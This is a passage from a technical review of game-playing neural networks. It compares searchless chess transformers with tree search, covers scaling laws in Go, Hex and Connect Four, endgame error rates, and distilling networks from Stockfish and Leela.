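| 270-million-parameter transformer | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Older Leela network, one-move value play | 2,168 | 92.5% | 249 |
| Older Leela network, policy-only play | 2,096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |

The margin of error on each rating is 36 to 40 points. The two policy-only ratings are 278 points apart, close to the 270 points the Leela team had reported.

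Evaluating each legal move added 92 points to Leela-CF and 72 to the older network, for 20 times the computation. The factor of 20 is Monroe and colleagues' deliberately low estimate of the number of legal moves, and the usual figure of about 30 would mean even more computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reported a smaller gain in an earlier experiment, in which a 243-million-parameter network played 1,000 games in each mode against the 270-million-parameter transformer. The smaller network rated 2,347 from its policy and 2,385 with one-move value play, a difference of 38 points.

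Networks with stronger policies tended to gain less from value play, perhaps because it had less to correct. AlphaZero, with the weakest policy, gained the most, and the strong transformers gained less. But the older Leela network gained slightly less than Leela-CF, even though its policy is nearly 300 points weaker, so the quality of the value output must matter too.

The 566-point gain from search in the earlier tournament is almost certainly a result for a transformer, although Ruoss and colleagues call the Leela network they tested, T82, convolutional. Miłosz and colleagues list T82 as a transformer with about 109 million parameters. It has the same width, depth and number of attention heads as BT3, which the Leela team placed 179 points above T78. T82 also rated 2,292 from its policy alone, almost 200 points above the convolutional network in the Chessformer tournament, which used the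 same anchor. Adding 179 to that network's 2,096 gives 2,275, close to T82's rating.

### Level with AlphaZero's search

Leela-CF with one-move value play is rated 2,466, about level with AlphaZero using 400 simulations, at 2,470. But the two never played each other, so the comparison relies on players that took part in both tournaments, chiefly the 270-million-parameter transformer, and is subject to rating errors from both. AlphaZero's rating with search changed by 32 points between the two versions of the Ruoss paper.

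The two programs also faced different opponents. Leela-CF's were all searchless, while AlphaZero's included Stockfish and Leela with search. If programs that search exploit a searchless player's tactical mistakes more severely than searchless programs do, Leela-CF's rating would have been lower against AlphaZero's opponents. A direct match between the two could easily show a difference of 50 or 100 rating points.

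Even so, the comparison bears on whether computation is better used on search or on the network, which the Go results left open. By Monroe and Chalmers' figures, one run of AlphaZero's network takes 1.77 billion operations, so 400 simulations take about 700 billion. Leela-CF reaches a similar rating with 152 billion, or about 230 billion if a position has 30 legal moves. A better network can therefore replace a short search by an older network and use less computation per move. These figures exclude the computation used in training, which for Leela-CF includes the searches that produced its training games.

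The result is different when the searching program also has a modern network. Leela's T82 with 400 simulations was rated 2,858, which is 392 points above Leela-CF with one-move value play. If the two rating scales are comparable, Leela-CF would score under 10% against it. T82's search also takes more computation, roughly 1,700 billion operations per move if one run takes as many as in BT3. A fairer test would let one network use the same 20 or 30 runs either to look once at every legal move or to do a small tree search of the more promising ones. Neither tournament included such a player.

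### The same network inside the full engine

With the search switched on, Leela-CF was also stronger than the older convolutional network. Monroe and colleagues ran both networks in the full Leela engine and played 2,000 games at each of three time limits. They set the limits by the number of simulations ("playouts" in their paper) that the older network could run over a whole game.

| Simulations per game | Leela-CF's advantage | Wins | Draws | Losses |
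|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 160,000 | 112 | 846 | 931 | 223 |
| about 320,000 | 111 | 806 | 1,008 | 186 |
| about 640,000 | 105 | 779 | 1,031 | 190 |

In a 60-move game, these limits allow about 2,700 to 10,700 simulations per move. The advantage hardly changes over that range, given the 7-point margin of error on each figure, so giving both sides more search did little to make up for the weaker network.

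Leela-CF leads the older network by 278 points when both play from their policies, but by only about 110 when both search. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the older network gains some 170 points more from search than the newer one. In the Ruoss tournament, AlphaZero also gained more from search (693 points) than the stronger Leela network did (566).

Go showed the opposite pattern. AlphaGo Zero gained more from search than the original AlphaGo did, and KataGo's strong network gained more than its weak one on hard endgames. The difference may come more from draws compressing the chess rating scale than from the search. About half of the games between the two Leela engines were drawn, even though Monroe and colleagues started them from slightly unbalanced openings, a common way to reduce draws. Network speed also affected the engine match, which gave each side equal time, but not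 the policy-only games, in which each side ran its network exactly once per move.

Leela's developers kept using search as their networks improved. In the final of season 26 of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), Leela Chess Zero ran a BT4 network with tree search on two graphics processors and lost to Stockfish, with 17 wins, 52 draws and 31 losses. That network has the same checkpoint number, 6147500, as the one Miłosz and colleagues started from, which they describe as the strongest searchless player in games between programs. Leela also used search in the three TCEC tournaments that, as Monroe and colleagues report, it won with Chessformer networks weaker than Leela-CF. One of these was the knockout event TCEC Cup 11, where it beat Stockfish in the final.

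### The dispute over "grandmaster-level"

Ruoss and colleagues called their transformer's play "grandmaster-level" because it reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess. In blitz, each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. The transformer's rating against other programs on the site was almost 600 points lower.

*Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a post responding to the paper's first version, disputes the label. A grandmaster needs a FIDE rating of 2,500, and Lichess ratings run higher than FIDE ratings for the same skill. The post's guess of a 200 to 300 point difference would put the transformer at roughly 2,600 to 2,700. But the difference may be larger for the strongest players. Magnus Carlsen's peak Lichess rating is 500 points above his peak FIDE rating, and deducting that much would leave the transformer at 2,395, too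 low for the title. The post also notes that the rating rests on about 150 games, all against people who had chosen to challenge a program and may not resemble ordinary players.

Ruoss's team replied in the comments that their program had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against people. The critic then withdrew the objection. A commenter who plays often on Lichess agreed with the label and said most grandmasters' blitz ratings there are between 2,600 and 2,800.

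The new evidence is favourable but limited. Six straight wins against that grandmaster statistically support only the conclusion that the program would win at least 54% of games between them. The opponents in the 365 games ranged from beginners upwards, so the small number of losses is weak evidence of how well the program does against the strongest ones.

Miłosz and colleagues prefer the word "master". They point out that nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls, which give players hours for a game, and they think the claim would have to be settled there. The only games against people that they cite from outside Lichess are a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2,100.

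Blitz games favour the searchless program. A person with two hours can check variations they would have no time for in blitz, but a program that runs its network once per legal move plays no better with more time. The transformer's 2,895 blitz rating therefore probably overstates how well it would do in a classical game, and no published result measures by how much.

The program that played on Lichess also had some help from Stockfish. Its network sorts the chance of winning into 128 bands, so when several moves all fall in the top band, it can't distinguish a quick checkmate from moves that make no progress, and it sometimes draws games it was winning. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had the program play whichever of the network's top five moves Stockfish ranked highest, but only when the network gave all five a win chance above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed. This rule applies only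 to games that are already won, so it probably doesn't explain how the program got into winning positions. However, Stockfish, which does search, helped finish some of the wins behind the 2,895 rating.

In the later version, Ruoss and colleagues say the grandmaster label currently holds only against human opponents. They also can't rule out that people would find weaknesses by playing the program repeatedly, since it always plays the same move in a given position. On this evidence, the transformer plays at about grandmaster strength in online blitz, and its strength in slower games is unknown. Leela-CF is rated above the transformer, by 75 points when it plays from its policy and 167 with one-move value play, but only in games between programs. Calling it a grandmaster relies on the transformer's blitz record and on the assumption that its advantage over the transformer would carry over to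 games against people.

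## How strength grows with the amount of search

KataGo keeps getting stronger over many doublings of search. In tests by Wang and colleagues, its Latest network gained 325 Elo points from searching 8 simulations per move and 1,762 from searching 512, an average of about 240 points for each of the six doublings from 8 to 512. At that rate, a program that searched twice as much as an opponent with the same network would score 80%.

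The first few simulations added less. Policy-only play runs the network once, so going from there to 8 simulations is three doublings, which added only about 108 points each. A very short search often ends with the policy's own first choice, as in the two-move example.

### Larger searches in Go

Wang and colleagues' extrapolation for KataGo's 2019 network gives a gain of 148 points per doubling between 1,600 and 80,000 simulations. This is lower than 240, but the difference may not mean diminishing returns, because the two figures come from different networks. A straight-line extrapolation also can't show whether the gain keeps falling.

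*ELF OpenGo* (2019), the paper on Facebook's Go program, reports games covering part of that range. The final network played itself with one side using twice as many simulations (called "rollouts" in the paper) as the other, at settings from 800 to 25,600. With the larger search, White won 80–90% of games, but Black won only 55–75%, and close to 50% at the largest settings. Facebook's team concluded that the program had reached a skill ceiling as Black.

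Those win rates also include any advantage one colour has at equal search. White receives 7.5 points for moving second, and the team suggests that this bonus matters a great deal. Let g be the Elo gain from doubling the search and h White's Elo advantage at equal search. White leads by g + h when it has the larger search, and Black leads by g − h when it does. At the largest settings, g + h is between 240 and 380 and g − h is near zero, so g is between 120 and 190. If Black's 75% comes from the smallest settings, g is between 215 and 285 at those settings.

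On this reading, the gain from doubling the search shrank by perhaps a third to a half, and Black's apparent ceiling comes partly from White's growing advantage. KataGo's gain fell by a similar proportion, from 240 to 148 points. Because a network playing itself might exaggerate the benefit of search, the team also tested the final network against an earlier one and found that doubling was still worth about 200 points.

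### Chess curves flatten sooner

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) reports the most detailed chess measurements. Braun trained a small network of 6.32 million parameters for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. It then played 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, which was limited to a fixed number of positions per move. Braun took the ratings from a published calibration of Stockfish at those limits.

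| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain over the row above | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-only play | 1,658 | | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 41 |

Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points, and the choice of opponent can change it by more than that. With 1,000 simulations, the network's rating was 2,823 against one Stockfish setting and 2,925 against another. For the two largest simulation counts, Braun ran several lines of search at once, which saves time but makes each simulation less well informed. At 1,000 simulations, running 16 lines at once lowered the rating by about 45 points. Even if the loss were as large at 100,000 simulations, it would explain little of the fall in rating gain per tenfold increase in simulations, from 469 points to 137.

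Draws explain some of it, as they made up 56 of the 100 games in the match that set the top rating. The chosen move still changed well beyond the small search budgets. With 600 simulations, the network picked the same move as it did with 10,000 in only 72% of positions.

Silver and colleagues, who developed AlphaZero, also published curves for chess and shogi. They plotted strength against thinking time for AlphaZero, Stockfish and Elmo, a champion shogi program, using the opponents' strength at 40 milliseconds per move as the baseline. AlphaZero gained more from extra time than either opponent, although it examined about a thousandth as many positions per second. Silver and colleagues took this as evidence against the common belief that alpha-beta search is the better method for these games. They gave the curves only as graphs and did not state the gain per doubling of thinking time. Stockfish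 then used a hand-written evaluation function, which a neural network has since replaced, so the comparison may no longer hold.

### Weak and strong networks

Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo networks of different strengths at different amounts of search. Over the range they tested, each doubling of simulations raised a network's rating by a nearly constant number of Elo points, and this gain was about the same for weak and strong networks.

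Parallel lines also mean that switching to a better network adds as much strength as multiplying the amount of search by a fixed factor. The 2019 KataGo network with 1,600 simulations was 823 points stronger than Latest without search. Interpolating between Latest's ratings at 8 and 512 simulations suggests that it needs about 34 simulations to make up that difference, nearly 50 times fewer. The saving in computation is closer to tenfold, because Latest is a larger network and its dimensions suggest that each run takes about five times as much computation.

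The chess results are less consistent. Braun trained a small network to copy a larger one, and the copy trailed by 176 points when both used 25 simulations and by 258 when both used 250. A still smaller copy of Braun's final network trailed it by 417 points at 10,000 simulations and 378 at 100,000, a change within the margin of error. In the Leela Chess Zero matches, the newer network's lead shrank when both sides searched, though frequent draws may explain much of the drop.

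### Exchanging search for training

If a better network adds as much strength as multiplying the search by a fixed factor, more training should be able to replace some of the search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose Hex because its difficulty is easy to vary by changing the board size.

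For "Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games" (2021), Andy Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against one another, with 1,024 games per pair. He then played the best snapshots against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and set perfect play at 0 Elo. His scale therefore has a known maximum, which Go and chess ratings lack. The best snapshots were as strong as MoHex.

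With a search of 64 nodes per move, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points until the models reached perfect play. Adding one row and column to the board multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by seven.

Jones then took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied the search from 1 node, which is just the network's own choice, to 512. As the search grew, each snapshot's rating rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. For a given rating, ten times the training compute replaced about fifteen times the playing-time compute, and this rate stayed the same until the search was down to a single node.

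Offsetting a 15-fold cut in search takes about 10 times the training compute. Replacing a 512-node search entirely therefore takes about 200 times the training compute, because 512 is about 15^2.3 and 10^2.3 is about 200. In general, offsetting a cut in search by a factor of R takes about R^0.85 times the training compute.

Jones had expected a gain in strength to take much less compute during play than in training, and was surprised that one kind of compute could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move only in the current position, while training has to improve the network's choices across all the positions that might arise. Training therefore takes far more compute in total, but every later move benefits from it without further training.

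### When the extra training pays

Replacing search with more training saves computation only if the network will play enough moves, and Jones doesn't calculate how many. Let T be the number of network runs in the original training and M the number of moves the finished program will play. The total is T + 512M network runs with a 512-node search and about 200T + M without search. These totals are equal when M is about 0.39T, so the program without search uses less computation only if it plays more than about 390 moves for every 1,000 network runs in the original training.

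| Search after extra training | Training compute | Network runs saved per move | Moves needed to break even, per 1,000 runs in the original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 nodes | 1.8 times | 256 | 3 |
| 64 nodes | 5.9 times | 448 | 11 |
| 8 nodes | 34 times | 504 | 66 |
| 1 node (policy-only play) | 200 times | 511 | 390 |

Early halvings of the search save more computation than the extra training needed to make up for them, but the last halving rarely does. Going from two nodes to one saves a single network run per move and adds about 90 times the original training compute. For a program that will play a given number of moves, the formula makes total computation lowest when playing uses about 85% as much computation as training. The more moves a program will play, the more it should therefore be trained and the less it should search per move.

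Training Braun's chess network took an estimated 100 billion simulations. Suppose training could replace search in chess at the same rate as in Hex. A network that played as well without search as Braun's does with 512 simulations per move would then have to play some 39 billion moves, or about 750 million games, before the computation it saved on search equaled the extra computation used in training. A popular online service might reach that number, but a program built for tournaments would not. A tight limit on time per move could justify the extra training sooner.

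This arithmetic holds only if one run of the network takes the same amount of compute in every version. Usually, some of the extra training compute goes into a larger network, which needs more compute per run and so moves the break-even point further away.

The amount of search needed to make up for less training may also be different in games larger than 9×9 Hex, where a network of about 500,000 parameters is enough for perfect play and can be trained in under three hours on a single graphics card. Jones also modified the search to work with far fewer nodes than usual, so 512 nodes in his experiment may correspond to a much larger search in another program.

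Playing strength also depends on the amount of search used during training, which Jones kept at 64 nodes. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied it for AlphaZero in 9×9 Go. With a small training budget, a version that ran 8 simulations per move won 69% of its games against a fixed opponent, while one that ran 64 won only 15%. With the largest budget, the 16-simulation version did best, winning 89%, and the 64-simulation version won 72%. A developer who tuned this setting might reach the same strength with less training than Jones's rate implies.

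### Scaling laws in other games

Jones compares his training results to a game of chance in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as the opponent wins two-thirds of the time, close to what Jones saw in Hex. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of language-model agents, uses the same game as a reference line, in which independent attempts gain exactly 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute.

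| What grows | Elo points per tenfold increase | Expected score with twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's search, 8 to 512 simulations | 800 | 80% |
| ELF OpenGo's search | about 660 | 76% |
| Training compute in Hex | 500 | 70% |
| Braun's chess search, 100 to 1,000 simulations | 469 | 69% |
| Independent random attempts | 400 | 67% |
| Training compute in Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 59% |
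| Braun's chess search, 10,000 to 100,000 simulations | 137 | 56% |

Search in Go does better than independent guessing, perhaps because each simulation uses the results of earlier ones. Chess search starts above the reference line but falls well below it as the amount of search grows. The chess figures are hard to compare with the rest because chess games can end in draws, while the random-number game always has a winner.

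The figure for Connect Four and Pentago comes from Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. They describe the results as power laws, using the fact that an Elo rating is a logarithm. If each player has a strength γ and scores γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂) on average against an opponent, then

Elo = 400 log₁₀ γ

If a rating rises by c points for every tenfold increase in a resource X, γ therefore grows as X^(c/400). In both games, γ grew as training compute to the power 0.55. When training was long enough not to limit the result, γ grew as the number of network parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. Jones's Hex results correspond to an exponent of about 1.3 for training compute. Neumann and Gros don't know why their exponent is so much lower, but suggest the games or the network shapes may be responsible.

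They also tested how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between the network and the search during play. In Connect Four, they gave fully trained networks of different sizes the same compute per move, so the larger ones ran fewer simulations. Strength rose with network size at first, but this trend ended once the networks were so large that they had too little compute left for search. With a larger budget, the trend continued to larger networks. The best player at a given budget therefore combined a medium-sized network with some search. Neither the Go nor the chess tournaments had tested this tradeoff directly.

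Neumann and Gros extrapolate from their results to suggest that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have used networks up to 100 times larger for the same training compute. They caution that Go, chess and shogi may follow a different scaling law. They also note that a smaller network allows more simulations when time per move is limited, so DeepMind's choice of smaller networks may have been sensible for programs that search.

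Larger networks don't always play better, even when there is still room to improve. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that networks for checkers and the African board game Oware grew stronger with size up to a point and then weaker, with the search fixed at 300 simulations. The networks had not reached perfect play, since Oware networks trained with different settings were stronger. In these two games, many lines of play lead to the same few endings, so late positions appear unusually often in training. The largest networks became more accurate on those positions and less accurate on the early ones, which mattered more.

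### Endgames with known answers

In chess endgames, researchers can count mistakes directly instead of inferring them from ratings, because databases called tablebases list the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, including kings. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller tested two Leela Chess Zero networks on all the non-trivial endgames with three or four pieces. One network was from near the start of training, and the other was the best of its series up to May 2021. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

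Their counts for the six types of four-piece endgame, which together have 20.6 million positions, give these error rates:

| Network | Policy-only play | 400 simulations | Reduction in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10.0% | 0.83% | 12-fold |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% | 67-fold |

The strong network made fewer mistakes without search than the weak one made with 400 simulations. Search removed far more mistakes from the weak network's play, but a larger share of the strong network's. In 54,000 positions with three pieces, the strong network made only five mistakes without search, and search corrected all of them.

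Longer searches reduced errors further. In winning positions where each side has a king and a pawn, the strong network's error rate was 0.44% without search, 0.010% with 400 simulations, 0.0033% with 800 and 0.0015% with 1,600. Haque and colleagues looked more closely at the queen-against-rook endgame and found that the remaining mistakes came in positions where the win, or the punishment for a wrong move, was many moves away.

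Search occasionally made the choice of move worse. In one position, the policy correctly ranked a winning pawn move first, but the value network rated a drawing king move higher. The program played the king move with searches of up to 1,600 simulations. The search tree did not reach far enough to confirm the win until around 2,200 simulations, and the program played the pawn move from 2,700.

Mistakes also become more common as pieces are added. Sadmine, Husna and Müller tested Leela's policy on endgames with up to five pieces in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, using a version they set to a rating of 2,850. From their counts, the error rate was 0.9% with four pieces and 1.7% with five. The two groups contain different kinds of endgame, so the extra piece may not be the only cause of the increase. A full game starts with 32 pieces, and nobody can check most of its positions against perfect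 play.

Husna and Müller had KataGo play solved Go endgames against an exact solver. The strong network used 500 simulations per move and started each game from a position it could win with correct play. It won 90.8% of games from one set of positions and every game from an easier set. Many of the losses came in simple-looking endgames with long corridors of nearly equal value, where KataGo often chose a capture worth slightly less than the best move.

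In some puzzles, a longer search made KataGo's choice worse. In one, it found a winning move after 1,600 simulations and then switched to a losing one. In another, nearly all the simulations after the first 25,600 went to a losing move. The puzzles come from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames and are decided by half a point, so they are harder than most positions in ordinary games.

### Why the gap must close near perfect play

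Search cannot improve a policy that never makes a mistake, so the Elo gap must eventually shrink to zero. The endgame error rates help show when this happens. Suppose two players start from a drawn position, each makes 50 moves, and the first mistake loses the game. One plays from its policy, the other uses 400 simulations, and the four-piece error rates apply to every move. In real games, opponents often miss mistakes and error rates vary by position.

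With the weak network, almost every game contains a mistake, and the policy-only player usually makes it first. The searching player scores about 92.5%, a gap of roughly 435 Elo points. With the strong network, the policy-only player plays 89% of games without a mistake. Most games are draws, and the searching player scores about 55%, a gap of 37 points, even though search removes a larger share of the mistakes than it does with the weak network.

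As long as most games contain mistakes, the Elo difference between two players depends on the ratio of their error rates. A search that cuts mistakes by the same factor for every network adds the same number of Elo points to each, which would produce parallel lines like KataGo's. The gap closes once a player can usually finish a game without a mistake. The curves level off in this way in Hex and Connect Four, where perfect opponents exist. Neumann and Gros's largest Connect Four networks came within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver.

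Full-size Go still seems a long way from that point. Without draws, one colour must win with perfect play. At ELF OpenGo's largest searches, the side with less search won about half its games as White and 10–20% as Black. Whichever colour should win, that side therefore lost about half or more of the games it started from a winning position. KataGo's newer networks are much stronger, but no comparable test has measured how often they lose such games.

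Chess is harder to judge because, as Silver and colleagues note, perfect play is believed to end in a draw. If it does, a program that drew 90% of its games against a perfect player and lost the rest would be rated only 35 points lower. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests that chess engines may keep improving for many orders of magnitude of compute. They may well keep making fewer mistakes, but their ratings from balanced starting positions can't rise indefinitely if the best possible result against good play is a draw. The flattening of Braun's curve is consistent with such a limit, although weaknesses in the network could also explain it.

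## Training networks to play without search

Distillation trains a network to reproduce the output of a slower program in one pass. The networks in AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero already learn this way, but their developers designed them to guide further searches. Several teams have since trained chess networks to play without search. Their work shows how much of a search's output a network can learn to reproduce, and whether the trained player still needs an evaluator to choose its moves.

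### Learning from Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from Lichess, which contain about 530 million different positions. For every legal move in each position, they had Stockfish 16 spend up to 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, usually called action-values. With a single copy of Stockfish, the labelling would have taken about 24 years.

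They then trained transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters to predict the labels. The network receives a position s and a move a, and it gives a probability for each of 128 bands of winning chance. The average over the bands is the move's score Q(s,a), and the program plays the legal move with the highest score:

move = argmax Q(s,a)

Memorised positions can't explain the networks' play, because almost every game soon reaches positions that aren't in the training data, and only 1.33% of the test puzzles start from a position in that data.

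The largest network takes 57 milliseconds on average to choose a move, while Stockfish needs about 1.5 seconds to score every legal move as it did to produce the training labels. In the tournament, however, Stockfish with that same time limit was rated 412 Elo points higher than the network, which implies that the network would score about 9% against it.

Larger networks narrowed the gap slowly. Increasing the size from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and increasing it to 270 million added another 40. At 40 to 60 points per doubling, a network would have to be roughly 100 to 1,000 times larger to match its teacher, and the gains may well shrink before then. Extra depth also stopped helping. With the number of parameters held fixed, a 16-layer network solved 81.3% of puzzles and a 32-layer network solved 79.5%. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation is still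 out of reach but leave open whether more scale would be enough.

### Copying scores or copying moves

Besides action-values, Ruoss and colleagues tried two other ways of turning Stockfish's analysis into training data. With state-values, the network learns one winning chance for the whole position, and the player uses one-move value play. With behavioural cloning, the network learns only which move Stockfish ranked first, and the player uses policy-only play.

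The comparison of the three targets used the 9-million-parameter design. Each pair of players played 200 rating games, and the ratings are relative to the cloning player's.

| Training target | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's move | Elo, trained on the same games | Elo, trained on the same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-values | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| State-values | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
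| Best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

Most of the action-value player's lead over the state-value player came from having more training data. A position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games supply about 30 times as many action-values as state-values. When all three networks trained on 40 million labels, the two value players were equally strong.

The cloning player stayed about 250 points behind even then. Ruoss and colleagues think this is because a best-move label doesn't record whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost the game. They suspect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all the moves would close most of the gap, but they did not try it.

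Some of the 250 points may come from extra computation during the game rather than from a better training target, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations. The value players run the network about 30 times per move, while the cloning player runs it once. In the Ruoss and Chessformer tournaments, one-move value play was worth between 72 and 215 points more than policy-only play with the same network.

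### A maximiser without a tree

The strongest player in this family does no tree search, but it picks the move that its evaluator scores highest. Whether that counts as "searchless" depends partly on the definition. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) classifies the same kind of player as a depth-one search.

The player picks the move with the highest score, so an error in the scores can lead it to a bad move. The network's input is only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. Such a move could score 95% when it is really worth 50%. Ruoss and colleagues added a hand-written check for repetitions that resets the score of any such move to 50%.

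Other errors have no such fix. In one game on Lichess, the network gave up a rook for a knight because it scored the resulting position as better for Black, the side it was playing. Stockfish's evaluation favoured White, and the chess masters who reviewed the game agreed with Stockfish. On the very next move the network's own evaluation had swung round to White as well. A search only slightly deeper would probably have reached that later evaluation before the program committed itself. (It won the game anyway.)

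### Players that never score a move

A network trained only on best moves needs no evaluator after training. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a 270-million-parameter network of this kind on Stockfish's first choices from the same dataset. It played weakly, with a Lichess rating of 1,550 in bullet, the fastest form of online chess.

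The missing evaluator is probably not the main cause. The network solved 58.8% of 1,000 puzzles, while the much smaller cloning network in the table above solved 65.7% of a different set. That suggests there was a problem with the network's training or its puzzles were harder. The network could also choose illegal moves, although it rarely did.

The limits of distillation are clearer in Chess960, which keeps the rules of chess but shuffles the pieces on each player's back row. In a tournament against Stockfish at its five weakest settings, the network came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Stockfish can apply the same search procedure to any starting position, whereas the network learned its choices from games that began from the standard one.

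Even a network trained to evaluate moves can play worse in Chess960 than in standard chess. Ruoss and colleagues' 9-million-parameter action-value network had a Lichess rating of 2,054 in standard chess, mostly against other programs, and 1,539 in Chess960. The network from Mészáros and colleagues did about as well in Chess960 as in standard chess against the mix of people and programs on Lichess. They suggest this is because people also lose the benefit of memorised openings.

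Ye and colleagues also built a player that works without an evaluator, but they trained its network to predict how the game would continue, using Stockfish's preferred continuations as training data. Their program, DiffuSearch, predicts a line of four moves and the positions between them. It starts from blanks, revises the whole line over 20 passes, and then plays the first move.

DiffuSearch, with 7 million parameters and 100,000 training games, reached a rating of 1,995. A network of the same size that predicted only the next move reached 1,467, and adding a tree search of 100 simulations raised that to just 1,469. DiffuSearch beat explicit search by more than 500 points, but the search added so little because its value network was inaccurate. Picking the move that network rated highest, without further search, gave a rating of only 1,078. Ruoss and colleagues used 100 times as many games,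 and nobody has compared DiffuSearch with explicit search at that scale.

The ablations are more informative. Ye and colleagues measured how often the network chose Stockfish's move after training on 10,000 games.

| What the network learned to predict | Agreement with Stockfish's move |
|---|---|
| The next move only | 22.1% |
| Also a continuation of random moves and unrelated positions | 22.7% |
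| Also a continuation of random moves and the positions they lead to | 39.5% |
| Also Stockfish's continuation | 41.3% |
| Stockfish's continuation with a winning chance at each step | 40.7% |

At this small scale, most of the improvement came from learning to predict how moves change the board, even when the moves were random. Adding value estimates to the continuation brought no further gain.

### Learning from Leela's searches

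Chessformer, the design behind the strongest searchless players so far, learned from tree search instead of from Stockfish. Generating self-play games takes by far the most computation in AlphaZero's method, because each move requires hundreds of network runs. Monroe and colleagues avoided this computation by reusing games from an April 2024 Leela training run, in which a transformer with about 100 million parameters ran 600 search simulations ("nodes" in the paper) for each move. They kept only games played after the program's strength had levelled off.

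The new network learned from the visit counts and results of these games, as AlphaZero's does, but it never produced games of its own. The largest version, Leela-CF, has 191 million parameters and became stronger than the network that generated the games.

Surpassing the teacher's network is easier than surpassing the teacher itself, which also searched. No published match compares Leela-CF playing from its policy with the teacher using 600 simulations. Leela's T82, a transformer of about the same size as the teacher, is a rough substitute. With 400 simulations it was rated 2,858, which is 484 points above the 2,374 of Leela-CF's policy on a similar scale. If this comparison is fair, the gap between Leela-CF's policy and its teacher is about as large as the gap between the Stockfish-trained transformer and Stockfish.

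Monroe and colleagues also compared students trained on games played by convolutional networks with those trained on games played by Chessformers, and found them almost equally strong. They infer that the strength of the searching teacher matters far more than the type of network it uses.

The experiment supports only half of that inference. It shows that the type of network made little difference, but the paper includes no test that varied the teacher's strength. Ruoss and colleagues came close to such a test by changing how long Stockfish had to label each move. Their 9-million-parameter network solved 84.0% of 1,000 puzzles after training on 50-millisecond labels and 83.3% after training on 500-millisecond labels, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Either the extra time improved the labels too little to matter, or the network was too small to benefit, so a stronger teacher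 may still help a larger network.

### Why imitating a search is the wrong target

Miłosz and colleagues argue that training a network to imitate a search does not teach it quite what it needs to play alone. One problem is that the network learns to predict visit counts, which record how much the search examined each move. These counts are useful for guiding another search but are only a noisy guide to the best move for a player that does not search. For example, a sacrifice that wins only with an exact follow-up may suit a program that will search again on its next turn, but be a poor choice for one that won't.

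The other problem is that a network playing without search reaches positions that seldom appeared in its training games. This happens because those games were played with search, and the network makes different mistakes without it.

To address both problems, they took Leela's released BT4 network, which matches Leela-CF in size and accuracy, and trained it further on games it played against itself with no search at all. It played 1,024 games in parallel for 2,000 training steps, about two million moves in total. After each move, the value output supplied a measure of how well the move had turned out:

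A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

Here v(s) is the expected score, between 0 and 1, for the player to move in position s. After the move, the opponent is to move in position s′, so the first player's expected score is 1 − v(s′). If v(s) is 0.60 and v(s′) is 0.30, the move has raised the first player's expected score from 0.60 to 0.70, so A is +0.10 and training makes the move more likely. A negative A makes it less likely. Training also updates the value output at the same time, using the evaluation of the next position or, at the end of a game, the actual result.

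Without some restraint, this kind of training makes the network repeat whatever currently looks best. In one version, a single sequence of opening moves ended up with 99.9% of the probability. Miłosz and colleagues tested three restraints, including their own proposal, a penalty for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising.

| Restraint during training | Puzzles solved | Elo change | Wins, draws and losses against the original |
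|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no further training | 93.85% | 0 | |
| None | 94.06% | +9.8 | 326, 351, 323 |
| Bonus for spreading probability over all moves | 94.90% | −5.8 | 331, 323, 346 |
| Penalty for playing moves the original considered unlikely | 94.83% | +16.2 | 388, 314, 298 |
| Penalty for dropping the original's promising moves | 94.87% | +11.7 | 385, 267, 348 |

Each Elo figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. In these versions, the value output also controlled how randomly the network chose its training moves, making them more varied in games whose result was uncertain. Without that control, the paper's preferred penalty added 16.6 points, the largest gain in the study.

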